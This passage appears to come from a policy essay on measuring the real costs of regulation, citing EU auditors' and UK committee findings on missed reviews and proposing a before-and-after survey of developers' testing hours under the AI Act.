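Estimates can't be corrected unless somebody measures what rules cost. The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) examined 133 reviews of existing laws that four Commission departments had carried out between 2013 and 2016. It also covered the 34 laws the EU had adopted in those departments' fields since July 2014. Of these 34 laws, 32 required a later review, but nine had no clause requiring member states to collect data for it.

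Among the older laws, 73 of 102 had a review clause. The share varied by department, from 24 of 27 laws in the environment department to 11 of 26 in the department for industry and the single market. The deadlines and the type of review also varied. One law required an evaluation after three years, and another required only a report on implementation after ten. A law that sets a review date but doesn't provide for data will lead to a report, but not necessarily to a cost figure. The European Court of Auditors says the most significant problem with the quality of evaluations was a lack of suitable data for quantifying effects.

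A legal duty to review doesn't guarantee a review either. In Britain, departments used to miss more than 40% of the evaluations they had planned, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Why the RPC matters because independent scrutiny improves UK regulation* (2026). The Committee then started publishing figures for each department, which it says helped to greatly reduce missed evaluations.

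The improvement has since slowed. Gibson (2026), in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, counted 40 overdue reviews in November 2026, down from 47 in May. A review is overdue if the department hasn't done it by the rule's fifth anniversary. The transport department had finished seven of its nine overdue reviews, but four more had become overdue. The food safety agency still had the same six overdue. Two overdue reviews belonged to the former science and technology department, which was responsible for AI policy. Gibson, who chairs the Committee, points out that reviews can identify rules that burden businesses too much, so a government that wants economic growth also has reason to do them.

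In December 2025, EU finance ministers called on the Commission to compare the actual costs of financial services laws, once they apply, with the forecasts in the original assessments, according to the Council of the European Union. The Commission stopped its annual survey of regulatory burdens in 2024 and replaced it with a broader overview of simplification, implementation and enforcement.

The European Commission also plans to standardise the wording of monitoring and evaluation clauses and to use sunset clauses, under which a law lapses on a set date, more often. A sunset clause gives supporters of a law a strong reason to collect evidence that it works. It also gives firms a reason to report high costs just before the law expires, so officials should collect cost data the whole time the law is in force.

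For the AI Act, the most urgent task is to record the baseline, including how many hours developers spend on testing before the main duties start in December 2027. Under the Commission's guidance, an evaluation normally needs at least three full years of data, so a proper one can't start before December 2030. By then, few developers will remember their 2027 testing hours, and those that do will have a reason to give a low number, because it makes the law look more costly.

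Officials could survey a random sample of developers in 2027 and again in 2030, including developers of similar software that the duties don't cover. Suppose that developers of hiring software spend 400 hours a year on testing and records in 2027 and 700 in 2030, while developers of shift-planning software go from 400 to 500. The second group's increase suggests that hours would have risen by 100 anyway, so the law accounts for about 200 of the extra 300. This method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the law. It would underestimate the added hours if some developers of hiring software had started preparing for the law before 2027, so the survey should ask when they began.

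If the survey covers the same five duties as the 2021 study, officials can see which prices were wrong and correct those instead of applying one ratio to the total.
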